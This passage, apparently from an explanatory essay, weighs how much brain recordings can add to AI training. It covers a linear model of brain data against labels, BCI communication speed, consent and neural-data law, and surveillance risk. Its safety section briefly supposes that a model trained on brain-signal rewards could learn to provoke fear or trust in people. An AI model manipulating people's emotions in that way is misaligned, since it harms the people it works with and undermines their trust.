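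Ordinary training data was also very easy to produce for this task. The researchers trained the network on the 6,800 steps that the patients had completed, but generated 26,000 more by computer to test it. An engineer who wanted a better network could have generated more training steps.

For the driving task, nine healthy people steered a car through a virtual city while wearing 64-channel EEG caps. The AI model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, in this case 64, and then reconstructs the image from them. The researchers trained it on 12,000 simulated road scenes. They also gave it frames from the participants' drives and trained its 64 numbers to match the 64 EEG channels.

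The best setting reduced the reconstruction error on new scenes by about 11%, from 0.080 to 0.071. The network again learned sooner than without brain data, and EEG worked better than random noise. The researchers excluded five of the 110 training runs from the comparison because they became unstable.

Some of the gain could come from eye and muscle signals in the EEG. The team recorded the participants' gaze, steering and pedal use, so a useful control would be to train the network to predict those instead. The team also didn't use the autoencoder to drive a car. Its original designers built it to give a separate driving agent a compact description of the road, and Aquino and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would help such an agent.

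## How much ordinary training data is a brain recording worth?

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how many extra labelled examples would have improved a model as much as the brain data did. The experiments with speech, language and vision models don't show this, and nobody has measured scaling laws for training AI on brain data. Lewis and colleagues derived an answer mathematically, using a simplified model of a brain and a task. In their model, brain data can replace many labels, but only up to a limit, and the recordings are often not worth their price.

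### A simplified brain and task

Suppose an AI model has to estimate some quantity from images of 64 by 64 pixels, so each input is a list of 4,096 numbers. When a person looks at an image, their brain turns it into a smaller set of features, say 410. A scanner records noisy mixtures of these features in 10,000 voxels. The developer also has a set of images with labels, which give the quantity the model should estimate. In symbols,

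$$\ell = A^{\top}x + \eta_\ell \qquad r = H^{\top}\ell + \eta_r \qquad y = \beta^{\top}x + \eta_y$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\ell$ the brain features, $r$ the recording and $y$ the label. The matrices $A$ and $H$ and the list of weights $\beta$ turn each set of numbers into weighted sums. Each $\eta$ is random noise. The first comes from the brain's variability, the second from the scanner and the third from the labels. A brain sample is an image paired with a recorded response, and a task sample is an image paired with a label. The recordings are available only during training.

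The brain may not respond to everything that matters for the task. The mismatch $m$ is the size of the part of $\beta$ that lies outside the brain's features, when $\beta$ is scaled to size 1. In the main examples, $m$ is 0.05, so the features that the recordings miss account for only 0.05², or 0.25%, of the variation in the correct answers.

### Learning what to penalise

Training has two stages. The first fits an encoding model that must compress each image into 410 numbers before it predicts the voxels. This forces it to find the combinations of pixels that drive the brain's responses. The second stage fits the task weights to the labels, with a penalty on any part of the solution that lies outside those combinations:

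$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_i \left(y_i - \beta^{\top}x_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left\lVert (I-\hat{P})\beta \right\rVert^2$$

The number of labels is $n_T$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\hat{P}$ keeps the part of $\beta$ that uses the learned brain features, so $(I-\hat{P})\beta$ is the rest of $\beta$.

For example, suppose the brain responds to an object's shape but not its texture, and the correct weights are 1 for shape and 0.05 for texture. With few labels, ordinary training might give 1.1 for shape and 0.4 for texture. The penalty doesn't change the shape weight, but it divides the texture weight by about $1+\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 9, the texture weight falls to about 0.04, close to the correct 0.05.

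The same penalty makes the model worse once there are enough labels. If ordinary training already gives texture a weight of 0.051, dividing it by 10 makes it much too small, so the penalty has to weaken as the number of labels grows. With the settings above and a label noise variance of 1, a model that could use only the brain's features would do worse than an ordinarily trained one beyond about 1.5 million labels.

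### The exchange rate

The exchange rate $\rho$ is the number of labels that one brain sample can replace. If $\varepsilon$ is the model's error on new images and $n_B$ is the number of brain samples, then

$$\varepsilon(n_B, n_T) = \varepsilon(0,\ n_T + \rho\, n_B)$$

If a model trained on 10,000 labels and 1,000 brain samples does as well as one trained on 10,500 labels, the brain samples are worth 500 labels, an exchange rate of 0.5 labels per brain sample.

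To find a formula for $\rho$, write $d$ for the number of inputs, $k$ for the number of brain features and $\sigma_y^2$ for the variance of the label noise. When labels are plentiful, ordinary training has an error of about $\sigma_y^2 d/n_T$, apart from the noise in the test labels themselves. A weak penalty changes this error by

$$\gamma\lambda^2 - \frac{2\sigma_y^2(d-k)}{n_T}\lambda$$

The first term is the harm from shrinking weights that the task needs, and $\gamma$ is the squared size of those weights. The second is the benefit from shrinking weights that ordinary training got wrong because of noise. The best choice of $\lambda$ lowers the error by $\sigma_y^4(d-k)^2/(\gamma n_T^2)$. Adding $v$ labels would lower it by $\sigma_y^2 d v/n_T^2$. The two improvements are equal when

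$$v = \frac{\sigma_y^2(d-k)^2}{d\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = m^2 + \frac{\delta(d-k)}{n_B}$$

The quantity $\delta$ measures how much noise there is in what the recordings reveal about the brain's features. When the mismatch is small and every feature is equally noisy, $\delta$ is close to the noise variance of one measurement of one feature, on a scale where the feature itself has a variance of 1. Dividing $v$ by the number of brain samples gives the exchange rate:

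$$\rho = \frac{d-k}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n_B m^2/(d-k) + \delta}$$

The exchange rate rises when labels are noisy, because each label then gives the model less information, and falls when recordings are noisy. It also falls as brain samples accumulate, and falls faster when the mismatch is larger. For a given mismatch, a brain with fewer features is more useful because it rules out more possible solutions.

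The table shows the formula's results for the 4,096 inputs, 410 brain features and mismatch of 0.05, with a label noise variance of 1 and an illustrative $\delta$ of 0.9. Lewis and colleagues assume one brain sample every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour.

| Hours of fMRI | Brain samples | Labels they can replace | Labels per brain sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 180,000 | 158,000 | 0.88 |
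| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 764,000 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 18 million | 1.24 million | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.33 million | 0 |

A person who labelled one image every two seconds could produce 764,000 labels in about 420 hours, less than half the time it would take to record 1,000 hours of fMRI.

### A fixed number of labels

With unlimited brain data, $\gamma$ shrinks to $m^2$, and the recordings are worth

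$$v^\infty = \frac{\sigma_y^2(d-k)^2}{d\,m^2} = \frac{1 \times 3{,}686^2}{4{,}096 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1.33\ \text{million labels}$$

Doubling the mismatch to 0.1 cuts this to about 330,000. More recording can't raise the limit, because even a perfect description of the brain's features leaves out the part of the task that the brain ignores.

Even unlimited brain data is worth only a fixed number of labels, $v$, so it matters less to a developer who already has many. The share of labels saved is $v/(n_T+v)$, which is about 12% with 10 million labels, 1.3% with 100 million, and 0.13% with a billion. This formula is less accurate when labels are scarce. At 100,000 labels, the paper's more complete error formula gives a saving of roughly 84%.

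These savings depend on some mismatch between the brain's features and what the task needs. If the features contained everything the task needed, the model would have only 410 weights to learn instead of 4,096, and it would need about a tenth as many labels at any scale. With any mismatch, the percentage saved eventually falls towards zero.

If the brain's features had nothing to do with the task, $m$ would be 1, and under the formula unlimited recordings would still be worth about 3,300 labels. The benefit comes from the penalty, which shrinks the weights and so reduces the effect of noise. Lewis and colleagues connect this to the experiment in which Federer and colleagues improved object recognition with random numbers.

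A developer could get more from a penalty that uses no brain data. Setting $k$ to 0 and $m$ to 1 in the formula gives ridge regression, a standard method that penalises every weight equally, and this is worth 4,096 labels. The comparison model in the paper has no penalty, so a developer could get part of the calculated value of brain data without using any. This part is tiny when the mismatch is 0.05, but it could be the whole benefit when the brain is poorly matched.

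### The value lies in what the brain ignores

The penalty changes only the weights outside the brain's features. If the test images vary only in ways the brain responds to, those weights don't affect the predictions, and the value of brain data falls to zero as labels and recordings increase. Unlimited brain data is worth 1.47 million labels in the example when the test images vary only in ways the brain ignores, slightly more than the 1.33 million for a balanced set of images.

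This could explain some of the robustness gains in vision models. Suppose a model trained on ordinary photographs has to identify animals in grainy pictures. If the brain ignores grain, training on brain data will have reduced the weights that respond to it, so the model makes fewer mistakes. Mouse recordings may have worked this way for Li and colleagues, but blurring the images has a similar effect and costs almost nothing. Brain data is worth paying for only if it identifies irrelevant features that engineers couldn't have listed.

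A different change in the test images can make brain data harmful. The brain also ignores a small part of what the task needs, and the penalty shrinks those weights too. If the new images vary strongly in exactly that respect, the model's errors grow. Suppose the total variation stays the same. With many labels and recordings, the value of brain data is then multiplied by

$$2\bar{s} - s$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average variance of the test images across all the directions that the brain ignores, and $s$ is their variance in the one direction that the task needs and the brain misses. Both are 1 in the original images. If $s$ rises to 2 while the average stays close to 1, the benefit disappears. If $s$ rises to 3, using brain data is as bad as losing 1.33 million labels.

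This problem could arise with medical scans. Suppose a disease causes a faint texture that volunteers' brains barely respond to. The texture varies little in ordinary scans, so a model trained with brain data loses almost nothing by ignoring it. At a hospital where many patients have advanced disease, the texture varies much more, and the same model could do worse than one trained on labels alone. The calculation assumes that the developer set the penalty using the original images. A developer who expected the change could choose a weaker penalty.

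### When to buy brain data

Developers who already have suitable recordings can use them at little cost. For those who would have to make new ones, the decision depends on the price of a brain sample, $c_B$, and the price of a label, $c_T$. Lewis and colleagues combine these with the other quantities into a measure of how favourable the conditions are:

$$F = \frac{c_T}{c_B}\cdot\frac{d-k}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\delta}$$

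With a large budget, buying brain data is worthwhile only if $F$ is greater than 1. The last two factors equal the exchange rate when recordings are scarce, so the first brain samples must replace more labels than the same money would buy. The rule also requires $\delta$ to be positive, which it is not if the brain's features match the task worse than randomly chosen features would.

Even when $F$ exceeds 1, there is a point at which to stop recording. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the best number of brain samples as

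$$n_B = \frac{\delta(d-k)(\sqrt{F}-1)}{m^2}$$

The main text gives a different formula, which doesn't follow from the proof. In the example with a $\delta$ of 0.9, suppose a brain sample costs a quarter as much as a label, so $F$ is 4. The developer should then buy about 1.33 million brain samples, or 740 hours of fMRI. These replace about 660,000 labels and cost as much as 330,000, for a net gain of 330,000 labels. The best number of brain samples doesn't keep growing with the budget, so brain data ends up as a small addition to a large set of labels.

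fMRI is unlikely to be cheaper than labelling. In the example, the developer shouldn't buy any brain data if a brain sample costs as much as a label. The paper's plots assume a much harder task, in which the ratio of signal to noise is a tenth of the ratio in the recordings. That implies a label noise variance of about 15 instead of 1, so only about 6% of the variation in the labels is predictable from the images. Noisier labels make brain data more attractive, but even then the best choice is to buy none when a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label.

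If a person can label one image every two seconds, as fast as the scanner produces brain samples, the price ratio equals the ratio of the hourly costs. With labellers paid $15 an hour, a ratio of 20 means fMRI costs $300 an hour, including staff and volunteers, and research scanners often cost more than that.

An EEG cap costs far less to run than an fMRI scanner, but if its recordings have ten times the noise variance, each brain sample has to cost a tenth as much just to keep $F$ the same. EEG may also miss features that fMRI detects, which would increase the mismatch. Implants give cleaner signals but cost much more.

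Labels can be expensive too. If only a specialist can provide them, or if each one takes an hour of work, brain data becomes relatively cheaper. This supports the suggestion by Mineault and colleagues that recordings would be most useful for abilities that are hard to learn from ordinary data. But if a volunteer must also spend an hour on each problem in the scanner, the recording becomes expensive for the same reason.

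### Would the results hold for real AI models?

Lewis and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, and the two agreed closely. They simulated a system with only eight inputs because a full-sized one would have needed too much computing. These tests show the mathematics is right for the simplified model, but they used no real recordings.

The researchers also deliberately chose settings that favour brain data. The most important setting is the mismatch, $m$, which they set at 0.05 rather than measured. If the recorded features missed a quarter of the variation in the correct answers, $m$ would be 0.5 and unlimited brain data would be worth only about 13,000 labels in the example. Researchers could estimate $m$ for a real task by training a model on plentiful labels using only features that predict brain activity. The drop in accuracy from an unrestricted model would show how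 much the recordings leave out.

Another generous assumption is that the model starts with no knowledge. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned which features of images or text tend to matter, so brain data has less to rule out. Suppose earlier training had narrowed the 4,096 inputs to 500 useful features, including the brain's 410, and the mismatch stayed at 0.05. Unlimited brain data would then be worth about 6,500 labels instead of 1.33 million. This may be one reason Moussa and colleagues saw smaller gains from brain-tuning in larger speech models.

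The analysis also considers only one task. The same recordings might help with many tasks, and if 20 tasks shared them equally, each would bear a twentieth of the cost. fMRI could then be worth buying at prices that would be too high for a single task. But a network trained on the labels from all 20 tasks could also learn the features they share without fMRI, so a fair comparison would be with that network.

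Nonlinear networks could change the results in either direction. They have to learn useful features as well as weight them, so a good hint about those features might be worth more than it is in a linear model. Their error also tends to fall more slowly as data grows. In the linear model, a 1% reduction in error is worth about 1% more labels. If error fell with the tenth root of the number of labels, the same reduction would be worth about 11% more labels. Small improvements from brain data would then be more valuable, if they didn't disappear as the model and its training set grew. Only experiments that vary the amounts of both kinds of data can show whether the improvements would last.

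In the linear model, less noise means that fewer brain samples are needed to approach the limit of 1.33 million labels. More channels reduce the scanner's noise, though they can't remove the brain's own variability. To raise the limit, a device has to capture features the task needs and earlier recordings missed. Halving the mismatch would raise it to 5.3 million.

Recording more of the brain could lower a recording's value if the extra features had nothing to do with the task. If a better device captured 2,048 features instead of 410 and the mismatch stayed the same, the penalty would rule out far fewer solutions, and the limit would fall to about 410,000 labels. The mismatch would have to drop from 0.05 to about 0.028 to make up for this. Whole-cortex recordings would therefore be most useful for training if researchers could pick out the few features that matter for each task.

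## Could brain data change the pace or the safety of AI development?

Brain data could speed up AI development in three ways. Developers could train models on recordings, researchers could study the brain for ideas about model design, and BCIs could give people a faster link to the AI systems they work with.

### The supply of training material

Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of recordings, as Conduit says it does, and that the participants talked without a pause at 130 words a minute. The recordings would cover

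$$10{,}000 \times 60 \times 130 = 78\ \text{million words}$$

or about 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The true number would be lower, because people pause. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*. Ten trillion tokens is about 100,000 times as much as the recordings could contain. At 10,000 hours every six months, Conduit would need almost 50,000 years to record that many.

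Consumer headsets could supply hours of brain recordings much faster. If a million people wore one for an hour a day, they would produce a billion hours in less than three years. At 130 words a minute, that would be enough for ten trillion tokens. But people often wear these devices to sleep or meditate, the sensors are noisy, and most of the hours would come with no record of what the person was reading, saying or deciding. Brain foundation models, which are pretrained on brain recordings, have used far less data. Hanley and colleagues cite one trained on over 40,000 hours of EEG, some of it from implanted electrodes, and another trained on 6,700 hours of fMRI.

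A word paired with a brain recording might teach a model more than a word of ordinary text, but it would have to teach as much as about 100,000 ordinary words to make up the whole difference in volume. No published result comes close. In the worked example based on Lewis and colleagues' formula, a brain sample replaced about one label at best.

A small set of brain data could still be valuable if developers saved it for the later stages of training, as Donoso proposes, and if it contained something the model had not already learned from trillions of words of text.

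### Ideas for designers

The shortage of brain recordings matters less if researchers use them to discover a principle, because they only have to discover it once. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives an example from vision. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type repeats across the visual field. Convolutional networks use similar repetition, applying the same small filter at every point in an image, so they have far fewer parameters to learn.

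Nobody can predict when the next such idea will arrive or how much it will help. Engineers may also find the same design by trial and error. Adam Marblestone's plan to map the brain's reward circuits would make the search more systematic, but he admits the maps might come too late.

### Ten bits a second

Elon Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to build a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. Zheng and Meister reply that fingers are not what limits human communication.

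They measure human output in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. An expert typist who manages 120 words a minute therefore produces

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \text{bits per second}$$

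Speaking at 160 words a minute gives about 13.

To find out whether movement is the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate perceiving from acting. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits a second.

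Ten bits a second is only a rough average. The same survey lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages. The estimates differ partly because studies account for predictable words in different ways. Even 50 bits a second is tiny beside the 1.6 billion that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

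If conscious thought runs at ten bits a second, that limits the value of recorded thoughts as training data. At that rate, 10,000 hours of thought would come to about 45 megabytes, roughly the size of a compressed transcript of continuous speech of the same length.

### Replies to the argument

Some scientists, including the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, accept the limit only for conscious activity. Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in The New York Times, that the rate would be much higher if it included the unconscious signals that control the body. Those signals could matter for training robots, which have to learn balance and grip, but they are unlikely to help someone send instructions to a chatbot faster. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that neural engineering may be unable to get around the limit.

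Paradromics, which promotes high-bandwidth implants, has published a longer reply by its chief executive, Matt Angle, titled *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle largely accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits a second. But he argues that a device may have to record far more than that to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate.

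Angle also argues that people care about more than the rate of their decisions. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball left when a screen shows a cat and right when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but a paralysed player who could only tell a robot "left" or "right" would miss out on the throwing, the aiming and the fun. This is a good argument for restoring movement and sensation with high-bandwidth implants, but it doesn't support the claim that such implants would let people direct AI faster.

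The ten-bits argument has a gap that neither of these replies covers. Every measurement depends on what a person eventually did, so a faster stream of unexpressed thought could exist without showing up in them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but doubts that reading such a stream would help much. A device that reads deeper into the brain would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, or had only read silently. The person would have to choose which words to send, and that takes time. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, and then sharply diminishing ones.

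### How fast are BCIs?

The table converts text speeds to bits per second using Zheng and Meister's assumptions of five characters per word and one bit per character. The conversion doesn't account for errors, which lower the true rates.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, at presentation pace | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink speech implant, company figure for 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
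| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Card and colleagues' participant, daily life | 56 | 4.7 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |

Scores for pointing devices are based on how quickly a person can hit targets of different sizes, so they can't be compared directly with scores for text. They also vary between tests. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits a second for an able-bodied person with a mouse, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4. The same experiment measured only 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a BCI that needs no surgery.

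The speech implant in Card and colleagues' study greatly helped the man who received it, but a healthy person would do better with a microphone. Even a perfect speech implant would give a healthy person little advantage over dictation unless people can think in sentences faster than they can say them.

### Slow trials and fast AI

Implants also reach people slowly. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North, and had added only about ten by late November. The company monitors each participant in its speech study for 12 months, and selling implants to healthy people would require more evidence of safety.

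Scores on ARC-AGI-2 jumped between the 2025 and 2026 contests, showing how much AI changes in 12 months. There is no sign that brain recordings contributed to that jump or to AI's recent results in mathematics.

AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

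If Anthropic's trend continues, people's typing speed will matter less and less. Google DeepMind's figures leave more room for a faster link, but the benefit would still be small. If a researcher spends a share $p$ of the day giving instructions, and a BCI makes this $s$ times as fast, the researcher's output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With $p$ at 10%, doubling the speed raises output by about 5%, and even an instantaneous link raises it by only 11%. The researcher still has to read and judge what the AI produces. If a team of AI agents writes a million words in a day, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 67 hours to read them, and a device that only reads signals out of the brain can't shorten that. This also weakens the hope that BCIs will help people keep up with AI well enough to supervise it.

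### AI may speed up neuroscience first

AI could affect neuroscience more than brain data affects AI. Neurologists may spend days reviewing recordings to find a few minutes of relevant activity. Brain foundation models reduce this work because they learn from unlabelled recordings, by predicting hidden stretches. Hanley and colleagues describe a model that, after fine-tuning on seizures recorded at a Czech hospital, needed no further training to detect seizures in recordings made with different equipment at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Neuroscientists also hope to use such models to predict an experiment's outcome before spending years on it.

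AI could help design better sensors too, as OpenAI expects it to do for Merge Labs. But it can't shorten a year of safety monitoring or replace the hours that volunteers spend in a scanner. If AI becomes capable enough to solve the main problems of recording the brain, it will have become that capable without the recordings. Brain data might still help make AI safer or more useful to people, but it would come too late to have caused the acceleration in AI development.

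### Consent for one purpose, training for another

Old recordings are the cheapest source of brain data, but many of the people who provided them never agreed to their use in training general-purpose AI. Hanley and colleagues explain that the need for labels used to give these people some protection. Recordings labelled for seizures could train a seizure detector and not much else. A brain foundation model can be trained without labels, so its developers can use the same recordings for almost any purpose.

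Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia shares EEG from more than 14,000 patients with researchers. Emotiv, which sells consumer headsets and neuromarketing services, has already trained a model on the hospital's recordings and its own. Hanley and colleagues imagine a further step, in which a university releases a medical model publicly and a surveillance company adapts it to track workers' stress and attention. Patients who agreed to "future research" could not have foreseen such a use.

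Mixing datasets makes consent harder to interpret. One model may learn from academic studies overseen by ethics boards, hospital records covered by medical privacy law, and headset recordings covered only by terms of service. Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers follow the strictest of these terms for now, check old consent forms before reusing data, and tell new participants plainly that their recordings may train commercial, general-purpose models. Following the strictest terms would mean that one dataset restricted to non-commercial research restricts the whole model to that use, which gives companies a good reason to leave such data out.

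Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because patterns of brain activity can identify a person much as a fingerprint does. A headset company might be able to work out that a customer took part in an epilepsy study. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on AI models for brain scans, but not yet on brain foundation models. Some headset companies also reserve the right to keep recordings after a customer deletes an account. Even if a company deletes a recording, its influence remains in any model already trained on it.

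Ownership of brain data is also unsettled. Firms have begun to license brain recordings to other developers, and this market could grow as device makers look for revenue. Hanley and colleagues would rather have institutions look after the data on behalf of the people recorded than have it bought and sold as property.

### The law on neural data

Five US states have passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill that the governor had not yet signed. States have mostly added neural data to the sensitive categories in their existing consumer privacy laws (Collins, 2026, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*).

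California's law covers measurements of the brain and of the nerves in the rest of the body. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that consumers can limit a business's use of this data to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service they requested. Someone with a typing headset could probably use this right to stop the headset company from training an unrelated AI model on the recordings. But they have to know about the right and exercise it.

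States define neural data differently, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* shows. California excludes anything a company infers from other sources, whereas some newer proposals include information derived from behaviour, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. If one employer estimates workers' stress from EEG and another from their typing rhythm, California's definition covers only the EEG.

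These laws also contain little about AI. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, told KFF Health News that the Colorado, California and Montana laws are meant to protect the data, not to regulate an algorithm that might use it. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, worries that recordings collected today may reveal much more in five years.

Lawmakers are considering stronger rules. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes bills introduced in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that in August 2026, companies, lawmakers and unions in California were arguing over how businesses could use neural data, including data about employees.

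No comprehensive federal law covers neural data in the United States. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* notes that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, covers recordings made in medical care but not most consumer devices, and that Congress has not passed any of the neural data bills introduced so far. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its rule on reporting breaches of health data probably applies too, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

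Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural implants, calls this the first national framework of its kind. UNESCO has also drawn up a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, but it doesn't bind governments.

The essay also proposes that implants decode signals on the device and transmit only the resulting commands, and that commercial devices read only from brain areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to more. Both rules would protect privacy by cutting off training data. AI developers who want to learn from human reasoning need raw recordings from the areas that the second rule would exclude by default.

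### Would brain data make AI safer?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that brain data could make AI safer. People cope with unfamiliar situations better than many AI systems do, and usually understand what others mean by an instruction. Training a model to process information more as people do might give it some of these abilities. It might also make the model easier to inspect, because its internal concepts would be closer to human ones.

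The evidence so far supports only part of this case. Brain data has made some small vision models harder to fool, though usually by less than adversarial training does, and it has not reliably improved models' moral judgement. The brain-tuning experiments measured accuracy and brain alignment but did not test whether the tuned models were easier for people to inspect.

A model that resembles a person may also behave badly, since people lie and manipulate one another. A model that predicts brain responses could help someone search for messages that provoke fear or trust. Using brain signals as a reward is even riskier, because it could train the model itself to provoke these responses.

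Better training data could speed up dangerous capabilities as well. A model that reasons more flexibly is more useful both to a scientist and to someone planning a cyberattack. The gains so far are too small to make this a strong objection to current experiments. It would become one if brain data started to work well, so researchers should measure both general capability and robustness and check which improves more.

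### Surveillance and coercion

Critics of thought-to-text devices worry about how governments and employers would use them. The blogger Nicholas Decker argues that Conduit's technology would greatly help dictators if it worked. In his view, authoritarian governments can already suppress crowds, and they fall when soldiers refuse to shoot or powerful insiders turn against the leader. A government with a reliable loyalty test, he says, would need to screen only those soldiers and insiders. He notes that governments already give polygraph tests to people who handle secrets, and thinks the public has been lucky that polygraphs don't work.

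A loyalty test could be dangerous even if it weren't very accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 officers are disloyal and the test is right 90% of the time for both groups. It would flag 90 disloyal officers and 990 loyal ones. That evidence would be too weak for a fair court to convict anyone, but a dictator might still dismiss all 1,080 officers.

Decker also fears that people would be punished for passing thoughts. He sees little benefit in return, because healthy people can already type or dictate. AI agents increasingly work alone for long periods, which makes faster instructions less valuable. A reader replied to his post that reliable lie detection could free innocent prisoners and help strangers trust each other, and that the US Constitution already limits forced use. Those limits would not protect people under the governments that worry Decker most.

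Decker's point about dictation doesn't apply to people who can't speak. According to MIT's essay, withholding BCIs from them is not a neutral choice, and today's best speech implants read attempted movements from the motor cortex, not private thoughts. Developers of non-invasive decoders can also cite a safeguard, since the 2023 fMRI decoder failed when people deliberately thought about something else.

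These replies are convincing for current medical devices but less so for what may follow. Paradromics is already studying imagined speech, and Conduit wants to decode what people mean before they say it. Even if a decoder works only when a person cooperates, that is little protection against a government that can punish anyone who refuses.

Brain data could pose a surveillance risk even if it never improves AI. Surveillance requires only a decoder that works on unwilling people, and a large set of headset recordings paired with speech could help build one. Brain-tuning with fMRI carries less of this risk because the scanner isn't wearable. Governments and funders could therefore support brain-tuning research while placing much tighter limits on wearable thought decoders.
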